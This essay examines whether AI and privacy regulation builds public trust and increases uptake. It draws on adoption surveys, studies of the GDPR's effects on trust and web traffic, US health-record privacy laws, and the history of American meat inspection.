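Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% in 17 countries, while the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. The share who said their organisation used it rose from 34% to 71%. Brazil had the largest drop in the share of employees who trusted AI at work, from 77% to 56%, but use rose there too, as it did in every other country. People's views of AI's benefits hardly changed in most of the 17 countries, so a growing belief that AI is useful does not easily explain the increase in use. Much of the increase is probably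 due to ChatGPT, a free tool that anyone can talk to, which came out just after the 2022 survey.

The same thing happened among software developers, who know AI tools better than most people. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, surveys developers every year, and more than 49,000 took part in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI*, 2025). The figures below come from ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) and Rowe's *Developers Are Using AI More… But Trusting It Less* (2025).

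| Developers who… | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% |
| trust the accuracy of AI tools | 43% | 33% |
| distrust their accuracy | 31% | 46% |
| have a favourable view of AI tools | 72% | 60% |

The 84% includes people who only plan to use the tools, but ADTmag also reports that 47% of developers actually use AI daily and another 18% weekly. If the same people answered both questions, at least 11% of developers use AI every week while actively distrusting its accuracy. Different developers may have answered each year, which could explain some of the change.

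AI use in the United States has risen sharply even though many people are worried about it. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that in May 2026, 65% of adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. It also found that 69% expected AI to weaken the bonds between people, and that 22% of users said a chatbot had made them feel manipulated. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership that includes the Associated Press, found that daily chatbot use rose from 6% to 11% between 2024 and 2026 while the public remained sceptical. In September, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that more Americans expected AI to do harm than good in their daily lives.

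These polls show that use can grow without public confidence, but they measure worry and expectations, so they don't show that American trust fell. Opinion may even have improved recently. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reported favourable views of AI at 46% in October, up from 42% a month earlier, though a change of that size could be noise.

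Trust could still affect use even though the two moved in opposite directions. Better tools and pressure from employers may have raised use by more than falling trust reduced it, and use might have grown faster if trust had not fallen. But adoption at work doubled while trust fell, so lack of trust cannot have held back much of it. This is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's description of lack of trust as a main factor holding back uptake.

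Rising use may also have lowered trust by exposing people to AI's errors. The .48 correlation mixes the effect of trust on use with the effect of use on trust, so it doesn't show how much use would change if a law raised trust.

### Why people use what they do not trust

A person who can check an answer doesn't need to trust its source. Suppose an AI tool saves a programmer ten minutes when its code is right, which is 80% of the time. An unnoticed mistake wastes an hour. Using the code unchecked saves eight minutes on average but wastes twelve. If a three-minute test catches every mistake, the programmer gains five minutes on average, so even a programmer who distrusts the tool has reason to use it.

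If checking takes nine minutes, using the tool and checking its code takes the programmer a minute longer on average than working without it. Only unchecked use could then be worthwhile, and it is if the code is right more than about 86% of the time. Whether the programmer uses the tool now depends on trust, because using it means relying on code they haven't checked.

People also judge whether AI works separately from whether it is safe. In the Melbourne survey, 65% believed AI systems are technically able, but only 52% believed they are safe and ethical. In Finland, half of respondents thought AI provides a helpful service, and only a third thought it safe and secure. Someone who thinks AI is useful but unsafe may well use a chatbot for letters but withhold their medical records. That person would count as a user with low trust, and making AI safer might change which tasks they use it for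 but not whether they use it.

Other people use AI because they feel they have to. In the Melbourne survey, 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use it at work.

Research outside AI also shows that people's trust can be unrelated to their behaviour. In *Trust and cooperative behavior*, Bauer, Keusch and Kreuter surveyed people in Germany about what they expected to happen to their data, and found no relationship between these expectations and whether people shared it. Using many AI services also involves giving data to an organisation that could misuse it.

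Bauer and colleagues had expected a positive relationship because earlier experiments had often found one when they asked about specific expectations. In a British experiment, people's estimates of their chances of getting their money back strongly predicted whether they handed it to a stranger, but their general belief that most people can be trusted did not. Surveys about trust in "AI" ask a similarly general question, whereas people decide whether to use a particular tool for a particular job. A better test would ask people whether they trust a specific tool to do a specific task, then record whether they use it for that task.

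The British experimenters also asked people about their chances after they had decided, so some people may have been justifying a choice they had already made. Surveys of how far current users trust AI have the same weakness.

### What workers who avoid AI say is stopping them

Gillespie and colleagues asked the 27% of employees who never intentionally use AI at work why they don't, and let them choose more than one reason. The last column shows the most that use could rise if removing a reason turned everyone who gave it into a user.

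| Reason for never using AI at work | Share of non-users | Per 100 employees |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools are not helpful, required or used for the job | 58% | 16 |
| Prefers to work without AI | 19% | 5 |
| Does not understand how to use AI tools | 14% | 4 |
| AI tools are not approved or allowed | 14% | 4 |
| Does not trust AI tools | 12% | 3 |
| Has no access or does not want to pay | 12% | 3 |

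On average, 35% of employees in advanced economies never use AI at work. Persuading all of these non-users to trust AI would add about three users per hundred employees, and persuading them that it is useful would add up to sixteen. In the United States, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden, New Zealand and the Netherlands, 15% to 20% of non-users named distrust as a reason. If 35% of employees in those six countries also never used AI at work, five to seven workers per hundred would be staying away at least partly because of distrust.

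These numbers may be too low. Some people who say they prefer to work without AI probably distrust it, and counting everyone who gave that answer would more than double the global figure. Distrust may also limit how much people use AI and what they use it for, but the question went only to people who never use it. Even so, most non-users said that AI had nothing to offer their job, which a safety law will not change.

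Employers can keep AI out for reasons of their own. Workers who say AI tools are not allowed usually can't tell whether the company fears a data leak, doubts the product or is unsure what the law permits. If the reason is legal doubt, a clear rule could lead the company to approve AI without changing anyone's trust in it. That would be consistent with the European Commission's promise of legal certainty and with British police forces holding back from newer biometric tools without a legal framework. The largest possible gain in the table is four workers per hundred, about the same as the gain from removing distrust. But an unclear law could have the opposite effect, as it may in South Korea, where companies still can't tell which systems count as high-impact.

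Company approval also matters less for everyday use than it might seem. Among employees who use AI at work, 70% use free public tools and 42% use tools their employer provides. A cautious company may delay a new system for screening loans, but its staff may still ask a chatbot to draft an email.

### Why ranking countries does not settle it

Countries where more people trust AI tend to use it more. In the Melbourne survey, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI and 72% of employees used it regularly at work. In advanced economies the figures were 39% and 49%. The table shows some of the 47 countries, with their rank for use at work and the state of their law during the survey in the winter of 2024–25.

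| Country | Willing to trust AI | Rank for use at work | AI law at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79% | 3 | No general law |
| India | 76% | 1 | No general law |
| China | 68% | 2 | Binding rules for generative AI |
| Hungary | 54% | 45 | EU AI Act, duties not yet applying |
| Singapore | 50% | 14 | No general law |
| United States | 41% | 24 | State laws, no general federal law |
| Lithuania | 34% | 19 | EU AI Act, duties not yet applying |
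| Germany | 32% | 43 | EU AI Act, duties not yet applying |
| Finland | 25% | 34 | EU AI Act, duties not yet applying |

The countries with the most AI use mostly lacked a general AI law, while Germany had one and was near the bottom, but this is weak evidence that regulation discourages use. The EU's rules had not yet applied to anyone, so they can hardly have kept German workers from using AI. India and Nigeria also differ from Germany in ways unrelated to AI law. Half of the respondents in emerging economies had some training in AI, compared with 32% in advanced ones, and across the whole survey people with training were more likely both to trust AI and to use it.

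Within the EU, where countries are under the same law, more trusting countries do not consistently use AI more, although a supporter of the trust claim could cite Nigeria and India as evidence that trust drives use. Hungarians were among the most trusting in the survey, yet only the Czech Republic and Slovakia had less use of AI at work. Lithuanians were much less trusting and used it far more. Finland had the lowest trust of all 47 countries but more use than Germany and Hungary. The mix of jobs may explain some of this, since a country with many office workers has more tasks for a chatbot.

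Stanford HAI published a chart in 2026 that plots trust in AI against use at work by country. India and Nigeria are at the top, and the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Germany are near the bottom. The figures match those from Melbourne because both sources use the same survey, so the chart adds no independent evidence.

### State laws and searches for chatbots

American states might offer a better comparison because they share a language, a currency and the same AI products. In *State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools* (2025), Brandie Nonnecke of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, compared the number of AI laws in effect in each state with how often people there searched Google for three chatbots. The number of laws correlated with searches at .42 for ChatGPT, .46 for Gemini and .45 for Claude. Nonnecke concluded that state laws do "not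 hinder public interest in and adoption of" generative AI and may help drive it.

The three correlations all compare the same states using the same count of laws, so they are not three independent confirmations. If California is unusually high in both laws and searches, it raises all three. Nonnecke gives California as one example of a state that is actively making laws, and the makers of all three chatbots are based there.

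Both numbers are imperfect measures of regulation and use. A count gives a narrow law on one use of AI the same weight as a broad safety law. Searches are a rough stand-in for use, because someone who opens the ChatGPT app every morning may never search for it, and someone who does search for it may only want news of a lawsuit against OpenAI. The analysis also has no measure of trust, so it can't show that trust connects laws to use.

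Nonnecke lists other explanations for the pattern, such as better digital infrastructure, larger technology sectors and more AI in schools and public services. Any of these could produce the pattern even if the laws had no effect. AI use could also lead to the laws, since legislators are more likely to act on AI when many of their voters use it.

The claim that laws do not hinder adoption is equally unsupported. Suppose each AI law lowered a state's search score by one point. A state with a big technology industry would have scored 76 without any laws, but it passes six and scores 70. A state without such an industry would have scored 52, but it passes two and scores 50. The state with more laws still scores 20 points higher, even though laws lowered both scores.

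A better study would compare AI use in each state before and after a law took effect, and compare the change with that in similar states that had no new law. To test the trust claim, it would also have to survey trust in both groups before and after. If AI use rose where a law passed but trust did not rise, something else about the law would have to explain the increase.

### Where trust is more likely to matter

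The programmer's example suggests that trust could decide whether people use an AI system when they can't check it in time and a mistake would be serious, because they must then depend on it. Even then, trust affects uptake only if they are free to refuse the system.

Medicine often meets these conditions. Software saves a doctor no time if the doctor rereads the scan to check the result, and a patient can't check the result at all. Yet healthcare was the most trusted use of AI in 42 of the 47 countries in the Melbourne survey. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, argues that trust in AI diagnosis may come from trust in the healthcare system. If so, a rule for the software may add little where people already trust their doctors.

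Institutional endorsement could still help with tools that patients choose for themselves. *AI chatbots for health information-seeking and self-diagnosis among Saudi university students* found that students considered health chatbots more useful than trustworthy, and that institutional endorsement was a prominent reason for trust. The researchers argue that building trust may increase use more lastingly than promoting usefulness, which students already accept. This is some of the clearest support for the second link, but the study measured opinions and reported habits and did not test whether changing students' trust changed their use. Meanwhile, ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports that Americans have turned to chatbots for information about their own health while remaining sceptical of AI companies. Asking a chatbot about a rash takes little effort, and the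 person asking can still see a doctor.

In public services, citizens are usually subject to AI rather than users of it, as Knowles and Richards said of the public in general. Citizens' distrust then affects uptake only if complaints or lawsuits lead the government to withdraw a system. If a service is optional, such as a chatbot that answers tax questions, people who distrust it can phone an official instead. Biały and colleagues note that people tend to be more sceptical of AI that replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties than of AI that assists a professional. A rule guaranteeing a human decision might therefore increase the use of optional services, but people in the British experiment on visas and parking permits cared more about accuracy and the right to appeal.

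Self-driving cars are probably the best support for the claim that trust decides whether people use AI. A passenger can't check the car's decisions in traffic, a mistake could kill, and most people can travel some other way, so even a modest doubt is a good reason to stay out of the car. A credible safety test could remove that doubt, which passengers can't do by being careful.

Trust may also matter more for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, than for chatbots. A person can read a chatbot's draft before sending it, but may not see what an agent has bought, deleted or sent until afterwards. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled results from over 119,000 people and found only a small reluctance to accept AI, which has shrunk over time. But it also cites research showing that people who see AI as an agent are more averse to betrayal by it and hold it to a higher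 standard of trust. The surveys from 2022 to 2024 mostly covered people using tools whose work they could check, so they may understate how much trust will matter for agents.

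## Privacy laws: what happened to trust and to use

No AI law is old enough to show how people behave after years of living under it, but the EU's main privacy law is. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, requires every organisation that uses personal data to have a legal ground for doing so, such as the person's consent, and to let people see, correct and delete what it holds on them. In its recitals, EU lawmakers gave as one reason for the law the need to create trust so that the digital economy could develop, an argument they later made about AI.

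Evidence from privacy laws mostly doesn't support the claim that regulation builds trust and increases use. Researchers who looked for a rise in trust around 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, did not find one, and most studies of web traffic show visits to European sites falling or staying level. The evidence from American laws on health records is more encouraging. There, a privacy rule was associated with more use, but only in states that also paid for the technology.

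### Trust before and after May 2018

The most direct test is a German survey documented in *Trust, Privacy & Data Sharing* (Keusch, 2019). It used an online panel of adults, with quotas for age, gender and smartphone ownership. The researchers questioned 2,095 people in April 2018, a month before the GDPR applied, 2,046 in July and August, and 2,117 in October and November. Among other things, they asked how far people trusted various organisations that collect data, for instance to keep the data to themselves.

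The GDPR took effect for all Germans on the same day, so the researchers could not compare Germans with and without it. Instead, they estimated the effect of knowing about the law and, in an experiment, gave some respondents information about it. Neither method produced evidence that the GDPR had raised trust. This held regardless of how comfortable people were with technology, measured by the number of devices they owned. Awareness of the law did not change their worries about privacy either.

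Ignorance of the law explains part of this. The three rounds produced 6,258 answers to the question of whether people had heard of the GDPR. Of these, 3,793 were yes, but 1,250 of the yes answers came from people who could not show any knowledge of its content. That leaves about 41% of all answers from people who knew what the law was for. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the experiment told people about the law and their trust still did not rise.

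A better explanation is that Germans had seen little change by November, so they had good reason to trust websites no more than they had in April. Johnson's (2022) review, *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, reports that most firms in one survey admitted they were not yet complying when the GDPR took effect. In May 2018, websites cut the number of outside companies that tracked their visitors, but the number returned to its old level within a few months. Regulators complained about the online advertising industry but did not fine it until the end of 2020, two years after the last round of the German survey.

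Bad news may also have masked any effect of the law. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, broke a few weeks before the first round.

### More people knew the regulator, but no more felt in control

The European Commission's *Special Eurobarometer 487a* (2019) surveyed 27,524 people across the EU in March 2019 and compared some answers with those from 2015.

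| Share of Europeans who… | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| know that their country has a data protection authority | 37% | 57% |
| feel at least some control over data they give out online | about the same as in 2019 | 65% |
| worry about lacking full control over that data | 67% | 62% |
| read privacy statements at least in part | 67% | 60% |

The last three rows leave out people to whom the question did not apply, such as those who never go online. Within a year of the GDPR taking effect, two-thirds of Europeans had heard of it, and awareness of the regulator had risen by 20 points. That is high awareness for a regulation, but people felt no more in control of their data than before. Those who had heard of the GDPR were only slightly more likely than average to feel some control (68%). The share was higher among people who regularly shopped online (70%), whether or not they knew of the law.

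Johnson found the same in Norway, where researchers surveyed university students every year from 2018 to 2020. The students' awareness of privacy did not increase, nor did their sense of control over their data.

The Eurobarometer also contains the best signs of a gain. Worry fell by five points. Among people who skipped or skimmed privacy statements, the share who said they did so because websites would not honour the statements anyway also fell by five points, to 10%. Another 15%, or about one in eight of all internet users, said they did not need to read the statements because the law would protect them. These people trust the legal system the way Knowles and Richards hoped the public would come to trust AI. A further 17% thought it enough that a site had a privacy policy, whatever the policy allowed.

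Nobody knows how much of this improvement the GDPR caused, since most of the four years between the surveys came before it applied and the survey has no comparison group outside the EU. The improvement may not have continued. According to the European Commission's *Monitoring of the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles* (2025), 48% of Europeans felt that they had control over their own data in 2025 and 44% felt well protected online, both much the same as in earlier years. The 48% cannot be compared with the 65% from 2019 because the question was different.

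*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (Miller, Schmitt and Skiera, 2024) reviews laboratory studies in which feeling more in control of their privacy made people trust a website more and more inclined to buy from it. It also cites evidence that asking for consent can make people more aware of how much they are giving away, and more worried about it. The GDPR may have had some of both effects. But the laboratory result depends on people feeling in control, and the law did not produce that feeling in Norway or in the EU as a whole.

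People can value a privacy right without being reassured by it. Johnson reports that before the GDPR applied, Polish students said they would pay a total of €6.50 a month each for four of its data rights. Europeans also use these rights. Official figures in The Brussels Times' *Vast majority of EU internet users protected their data in 2025* show that 76.9% of internet users limited access to their data that year, up from 73.2% in 2023. Most had refused to let firms use their data for advertising. Someone who refuses may be confident that the refusal works or may distrust the company, and the figures don't show which.

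### Comparing changes inside and outside the EU

Researchers usually measure the GDPR's effect on use with a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change in visits among people the law covers and subtract the change over the same months among people it does not cover. This accounts for the summer drop in internet use, which a simple comparison of visits before and after May 2018 would mix with the law's effect. Nonnecke's study of state AI laws lacked this kind of before-and-after comparison.

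*Privacy Regulations and Online Search Friction* (Zhao, Yildirim and Chintagunta, 2021) analyses the complete browsing records of 6,000 people from the end of January to the start of September 2018. The table shows how many websites each person visited in an average week.

| Panel | Before the GDPR | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Spain (covered) | 53.2 | 51.0 | −2.2 |
| United States and Brazil (not covered) | 63.1 | 58.6 | −4.5 |

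People in Britain and Spain visited fewer sites a week after the GDPR took effect. But the drop was 2.3 sites smaller than in the other two countries, so the GDPR's estimated effect is 2.3 extra sites a week, about 4%.

This is only valid if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Zhao and colleagues found that their browsing began to diverge only in the week before the GDPR applied, which supports the assumption. The comparison is still imperfect because June to August is summer in three of the countries and winter in Brazil. The method also assumes that the law didn't affect the comparison group. Johnson warns that it partly did, since many international firms changed their practices for customers everywhere. If Americans saw GDPR-style notices because of the law, the method understates its effect.

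The estimates also depend on the choice of model. Zhao and colleagues' main estimate, 14.9% more websites and 44.7% more time online, is much larger than the result of simple subtraction. Their model uses logarithms, which probably inflates the figures, because going from almost no use to a little is an enormous percentage increase.

More browsing could mean that people felt safer online, as the trust claim predicts, or that they found it harder to get what they wanted. Zhao and colleagues say the increase fits both explanations, so they looked at searches. Relative to people the GDPR didn't cover, those it covered typed 4.8% more search terms for the same topic than before. They also looked at 10.6% more products in 6.2% more online shops, which suggests that finding what they wanted took more effort. Searches that ended in a purchase became shorter, perhaps because people went straight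 to shops they already knew. The number of completed purchases grew about six times as much at large shops as at small ones.

The rise in use that the study found therefore likely had a cause unrelated to trust. The study also missed the people most likely to benefit from reassurance, because everyone on its panel had agreed to let a research company record their browsing.

### Fewer visits, or fewer records of visits

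Most studies that tracked websites rather than people found that use fell. Miller and colleagues followed 6,286 popular sites in 24 industries for 10 months before the GDPR and 18 months after. They matched each site the law covered with five sites it did not cover, choosing those in the same industry whose traffic had moved most similarly before May 2018. They combined the five into a single comparison and treated the gap that opened between it and the covered site as the effect of the law.

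| Effect of the GDPR on… | After 3 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly visits | −4.9% | −10.0% |
| Number of different visitors | −0.8% | −6.6% |
| Visits per visitor | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| Weekly visits, smallest tenth of sites | −13.9% | −21.5% |
| Weekly visits, largest tenth of sites | −3.7% | −9.0% |

The fall in visits doubled over time, and by the end it came mostly from people who had stopped visiting a site. Miller and colleagues estimate that the fall cost the average online shop about $7 million in revenue. Nearly a quarter of sites, however, gained visits.

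Visits did not hold up better where any reassurance from the GDPR should have helped most. Visits to health sites, which handle sensitive information, fell by 15.2%, one and a half times the average. Countries where more people knew about the law did not do consistently better either. In the Eurobarometer figures, Sweden, the Netherlands and Poland had the highest shares of people who had heard of it, between 86% and 90%. Visits fell by 17.2% among Dutch users and 13.4% among Swedes, two of the largest falls, and by 5.6% among Poles, the smallest.

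Unlike most laws, the GDPR changed how traffic is measured as well as how people behave, which makes these figures hard to interpret. A website's own statistics leave out visitors who refuse tracking. If a tenth of visitors refuse and nobody stops visiting, the site still appears to have lost a tenth of its traffic.

Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, tried to separate a real fall in use from a fall in recorded use caused by visitors refusing tracking. They compared records from 2018 with the same months of 2017 for 1,084 firms that used Adobe's analytics software on their sites. Recorded page views by EU users and revenue from them both fell by 12%. In *Balancing act*, a policy brief for the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Goldberg reports that the visitors who remained in the records viewed more pages per visit than before, which suggests that less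 active visitors had refused tracking. From this change the researchers estimated that between 0.6% and 11.7% of visitors had refused.

That range leaves the size of the real loss very uncertain. Suppose a site's recorded page views fall from 1,000 to 880. If 11.7% of viewing now goes unrecorded, the true figure is about 996, and the site has lost almost nothing. If only 0.6% goes unrecorded, the true figure is about 885, and nearly all of the loss is real. Goldberg and colleagues claim only the lower end, a real fall in revenue of at least 0.4%.

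The 10% fall that Miller and colleagues found would fit inside this range, but Johnson doubts the kind of data they used. It came from SimilarWeb, a company that estimates traffic from several sources, including websites' own statistics, and Johnson says it is unclear how the company accounts for visitors who refuse tracking. Miller and colleagues answer that they compared SimilarWeb's figures with those of a second provider, which counts all use without needing consent, and that the estimated effect of the GDPR did not differ significantly. Johnson also reports a study of news sites, based on a third source, in which traffic was roughly steady apart from a small drop in pages viewed per visitor. The loss may therefore be anywhere from slight to about 10%, but none of these traffic studies found the general rise we would expect if the trust claim were true.

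Websites may have lost visitors under the GDPR without the law frightening people away. The real losses that Goldberg and colleagues could identify came disproportionately from visits that began with a click on an advertisement or a marketing email, so a likely reason is that firms had become worse at finding customers. Johnson's review also points to a shortage of new products. After the law applied, investors made 26% fewer deals with EU technology start-ups, compared with other countries, and fewer new apps appeared on Google's app store while more old ones left it. None of the traffic studies measured trust, so their totals would look the same if the GDPR had reassured a few people but weaker marketing had lost websites more visitors.

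### Customers who allowed more when asked

One company, a large European telecommunications provider, did better under the GDPR. Many firms had to ask existing customers for permission again in 2018 because their old permissions fell short of the new standard. *Consumer Consent and Firm Targeting After GDPR*, by Godinho de Matos and Adjerid, describes an experiment in which the provider emailed this request to some customers first and to others after a delay, so the researchers could compare the two groups while only one had received it.

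Customers who received the request allowed the firm to use more of their data, but they remained reluctant to permit uses that were sensitive or had little to do with their phone service. Sales to these customers rose, and more of them signed contracts that tied them to the company. Supporters of the trust claim hope for this outcome, since a rule gave people a real choice and the firm gained from it.

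But the result may have had nothing to do with trust. Many customers had probably never considered the question before the email arrived, and people can agree to a company's request without trusting it more. The researchers attribute the extra sales to the new permissions, which let the firm aim more marketing at households that responded to it. They did not find that customers felt reassured and sought out more to buy. The experiment also tested a single request from a company that its customers already paid every month, while most websites ask for consent from strangers who want to read one page.

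The way a firm asks for consent also affects how many people agree. The American Marketing Association's *Persuasion vs Transparency* (2025) describes a study of almost 1,400 firms' requests for consent under the GDPR. About half used persuasion, either alone (26%) or mixed with information (24%). Johnson describes a field experiment in which persuasive emails got more people to agree, and emails that combined persuasion and information did better still. A high consent rate may therefore reflect how well a company's emails are written.

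### Hospitals and patient records in America

American states offer a different kind of evidence, because some passed health-record privacy laws, some did not, and several changed theirs. Electronic records let a hospital store patients' histories on computers and send them to other hospitals, but by 2005 only 41% of American hospitals had a basic system.

The economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker set out two opposite predictions in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (2009). Privacy laws might speed up the spread of electronic records because hospitals could assure patients that the law protected them. Or they might slow it by making records harder to exchange, when easier exchange is much of the reason for having electronic records.

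The second prediction was right. By 2002, about half of the states had laws that restricted hospitals from disclosing information about patients without their express permission. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2008, Miller and Tucker used data on 2,910 hospitals and found that these laws reduced the adoption of electronic records by 24%.

In states without a privacy law, one hospital's adoption raised the probability that a neighbouring hospital would adopt by about 7%, because the two could then exchange records. In states with a law, the effect was close to zero, and hospitals were also less likely to choose software that worked with their neighbours' systems. The laws reduced adoption by making electronic records less useful, rather than by making people distrust them.

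States with privacy laws could differ from others in many ways, such as income or education. Miller and Tucker therefore used only the differences in law that they could trace to residents' taste for privacy, which they measured by sign-ups to the national do-not-call register and opposition to identity cards. This method assumes that privacy-minded residents affect hospitals only through the law. If those residents also objected to electronic records directly, the law would look more harmful than it was. As a check, Miller and Tucker looked at hospital software that brings no benefit from sharing and found that the laws had no significant effect on its adoption. That rules out a general slowness to adopt technology in those states, but not a specific objection to sharing records.

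In a 2005 poll cited in the study, 70% of respondents expressed concern about the privacy of electronic records. A privacy law could therefore have eased many patients' concerns, but hospitals in states that passed one still bought fewer electronic records systems.

### When a consent rule came with money

Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives*, reached a more hopeful result. They studied health information exchanges, regional networks that let unconnected hospitals and clinics share patients' records. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Privacy regulation can improve adoption of health information exchanges* (2016), they compared local healthcare markets in states that had taken different approaches, using twice-yearly data from 2004 to 2009.

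| What the state's laws offered | Effect on health information exchanges |
|---|---|
| Incentives, usually funding, and a requirement for patients' consent | 11% net increase in the likelihood of a working exchange |
| Incentives without any privacy rules | No measurable gain |
| Privacy rules without incentives | Fewer exchanges planned or working |

The last row agrees with Miller and Tucker that a privacy law by itself slowed progress. The first row differs from their result, but the two studies measured somewhat different things. Miller and Tucker estimated the average effect of all state privacy laws that covered hospitals, regardless of what the laws contained or whether the state provided funding. Adjerid and colleagues separated the laws by type, looked specifically at whether they required asking patients for consent, and covered later years, when states had begun to provide funding.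 They also counted working networks, while Miller and Tucker counted purchases by individual hospitals.

In the table, incentives alone achieved nothing and privacy rules alone did harm, so for the combination to work, the two policies must have changed each other's effects. Each probably removed the obstacle that made the other fail. A consent rule lets an exchange answer patients and campaigners who object to it, but somebody has to pay for a system that records who has agreed to what. Funding pays for that system but doesn't address the objections. Mello et al. (2018) similarly concluded that when hospitals and doctors blame the law for their failure to share records, their real worries are probably economic, and that lowering their costs or paying them more might achieve more than loosening the rules.

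This is the closest that the evidence on privacy law comes to supporting the trust claim. Exchanges in states with both policies also reported fewer problems with patients' privacy concerns than exchanges elsewhere, as expected if the consent rule reassured people and that reassurance made the exchange possible. But these reports came from the people running the exchanges, and nobody measured patients' trust. States also chose their own laws, and those that combined funding with a consent rule may have planned their exchanges better in other ways.

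### What carries over to AI

The GDPR's weak effect on trust should worry supporters of the AI Act, because the GDPR had a better start. Within a year most Europeans had heard of it, while few people in the Melbourne survey knew of any AI law. The GDPR also had regulators in every member state from its first day, and people saw its effects on almost every website. If all that did not make people feel more in control of their data, an AI law that few have heard of is unlikely to reassure them just by taking effect.

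The last German survey took place about five and a half months after the GDPR began to apply. The equivalent point for the AI Act, whose enforcement starts in August 2026, is January 2027. A survey that finds no change in trust then would repeat the German result but give little evidence of what several years of enforcement could do.

Evidence about consent requests applies less well to AI regulation. People experienced the GDPR mainly as an interruption, which took up their time and may have reminded them of a danger. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply to companies before a product is released, so they will not add another pop-up for chatbot users. This will make them less annoying but also less visible. The exceptions are the Act's transparency rules and South Korea's notices that a user is dealing with AI. People will see these and may come to dismiss them as quickly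 as cookie banners.

The costs of compliance probably carry over to AI, and they fall hardest on small firms. Johnson cites a survey in which 74% of small and medium-sized organisations had spent more than $100,000 on complying with the GDPR. Small websites lost more than twice the share of their visits that large ones did. The market for the tracking and advertising technology that websites buy also became more concentrated, and SIEPR reports that Google's share of it rose from 28.8% to 31.9% just after the law began to apply. An AI law could similarly move users from small providers to large ones. Total use might hardly change, but a researcher who looked only at the big chatbots would conclude that regulation had increased uptake.

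Privacy laws differ from AI safety rules mainly in what they control. The GDPR regulates what firms may do with data, which they use to find customers and tailor their services. It did not make those services better at their main job, and the state laws made the product worse for hospitals. A safety rule for AI can improve the product itself, for example by keeping a diagnostic tool off the market until it makes fewer mistakes. Since people use AI mainly because it is useful, such a rule could increase use without changing trust. A rule that limited the data an AI system could draw on would be more like the hospital laws and might have a similar effect.

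Privacy law also applies to AI companies, so it already protects Europeans when they use a chatbot. In the European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026), a summary of that year's survey, 39% of respondents named privacy or data protection as a concern that holds them back from using AI, compared with 36% who named inaccurate answers. After eight years of the GDPR, many people either do not know that it covers AI or do not believe that it is enough.

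Health information exchanges are the most useful precedent for a government that wants hospitals or schools to use AI. Use of the exchanges increased in states that both required consent and helped to pay for the systems, but neither policy increased use on its own. A ministry could similarly require hospitals to test an AI system and fund both the testing and the record-keeping.

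## Food and medicine laws: whether they restored buyers' confidence

Food and medicine laws are a closer precedent for AI safety rules than privacy laws are, because they control the product itself. In the food and medicine cases, buyers seem to have left after a scandal and returned after a law passed. But in most of these cases something other than the law could have brought buyers back, so the sequence alone doesn't show that regulation builds trust.

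Buyers have good reason to want help judging food and medicine. Marc Law's *History of Food and Drug Regulation in the United States* (2004) distinguishes experience goods, whose quality people discover by using them, from credence goods, whose quality they can't judge even afterwards. A diner who dislikes the soup can eat elsewhere next time, but someone who takes a tonic and recovers doesn't know whether the tonic helped. Bad sellers of credence goods therefore suffer little damage to their reputations. Some AI poses the same problem, since a rejected job applicant can't tell whether the screening software's assessment was fair.

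### American meat after *The Jungle*

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published in February 1906, described Chicago meat packers who rubbed sour meat with soda to hide the smell. The encyclopedia entry *Meat Inspection Laws* says that the book cut meat sales "almost in half" but gives no sales figures. Germany and France banned American meat products, according to Christopher Klein on History.com, and the packers accepted a law once they began to lose foreign contracts. Under the Meat Inspection Act of June 1906, federal inspectors examined animals before and after slaughter and continuously watched the meat being processed.

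The largest packers had seen the commercial value of inspection for years before 1906. *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024) quotes a representative of Armour, one of the biggest, saying in 1898 that inspection "acts as a guarantee by the government". A voluntary scheme for meat sold between states had existed since 1891, and its seal let the big packers charge slightly more. In 1906 they fought mainly over who would pay for inspection. The Senate's version of the bill charged the packers, while the House version, which became law, charged taxpayers. The packers' spokesman also wanted Congress to bring smaller firms under the same rules, because those firms had no losses from condemned animals.

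The big meatpackers believed that a government guarantee would sell meat, but they also stood to gain from an inspection law that burdened their rivals. The number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, and the industry estimated that the law had raised meat prices by about a quarter. Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, treats the law as a favour to big business. A big packer could want inspection for both reasons, so its support for the law is weak evidence that inspection reassured buyers.

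Export figures, which Newman also reports, are a better test.

| Year | US meat exports | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1881 | $134 million | European bans on American pork beginning to take effect |
| 1889 | $59 million | Bans in force |
| 1900 | $114 million | Nine years after federal inspection of exports began |
| 1906 | $115 million | *The Jungle* and the new Act |
| 1914 | $68 million | Eight years of compulsory inspection |
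| 1916 | $198 million | European governments buying for the war |

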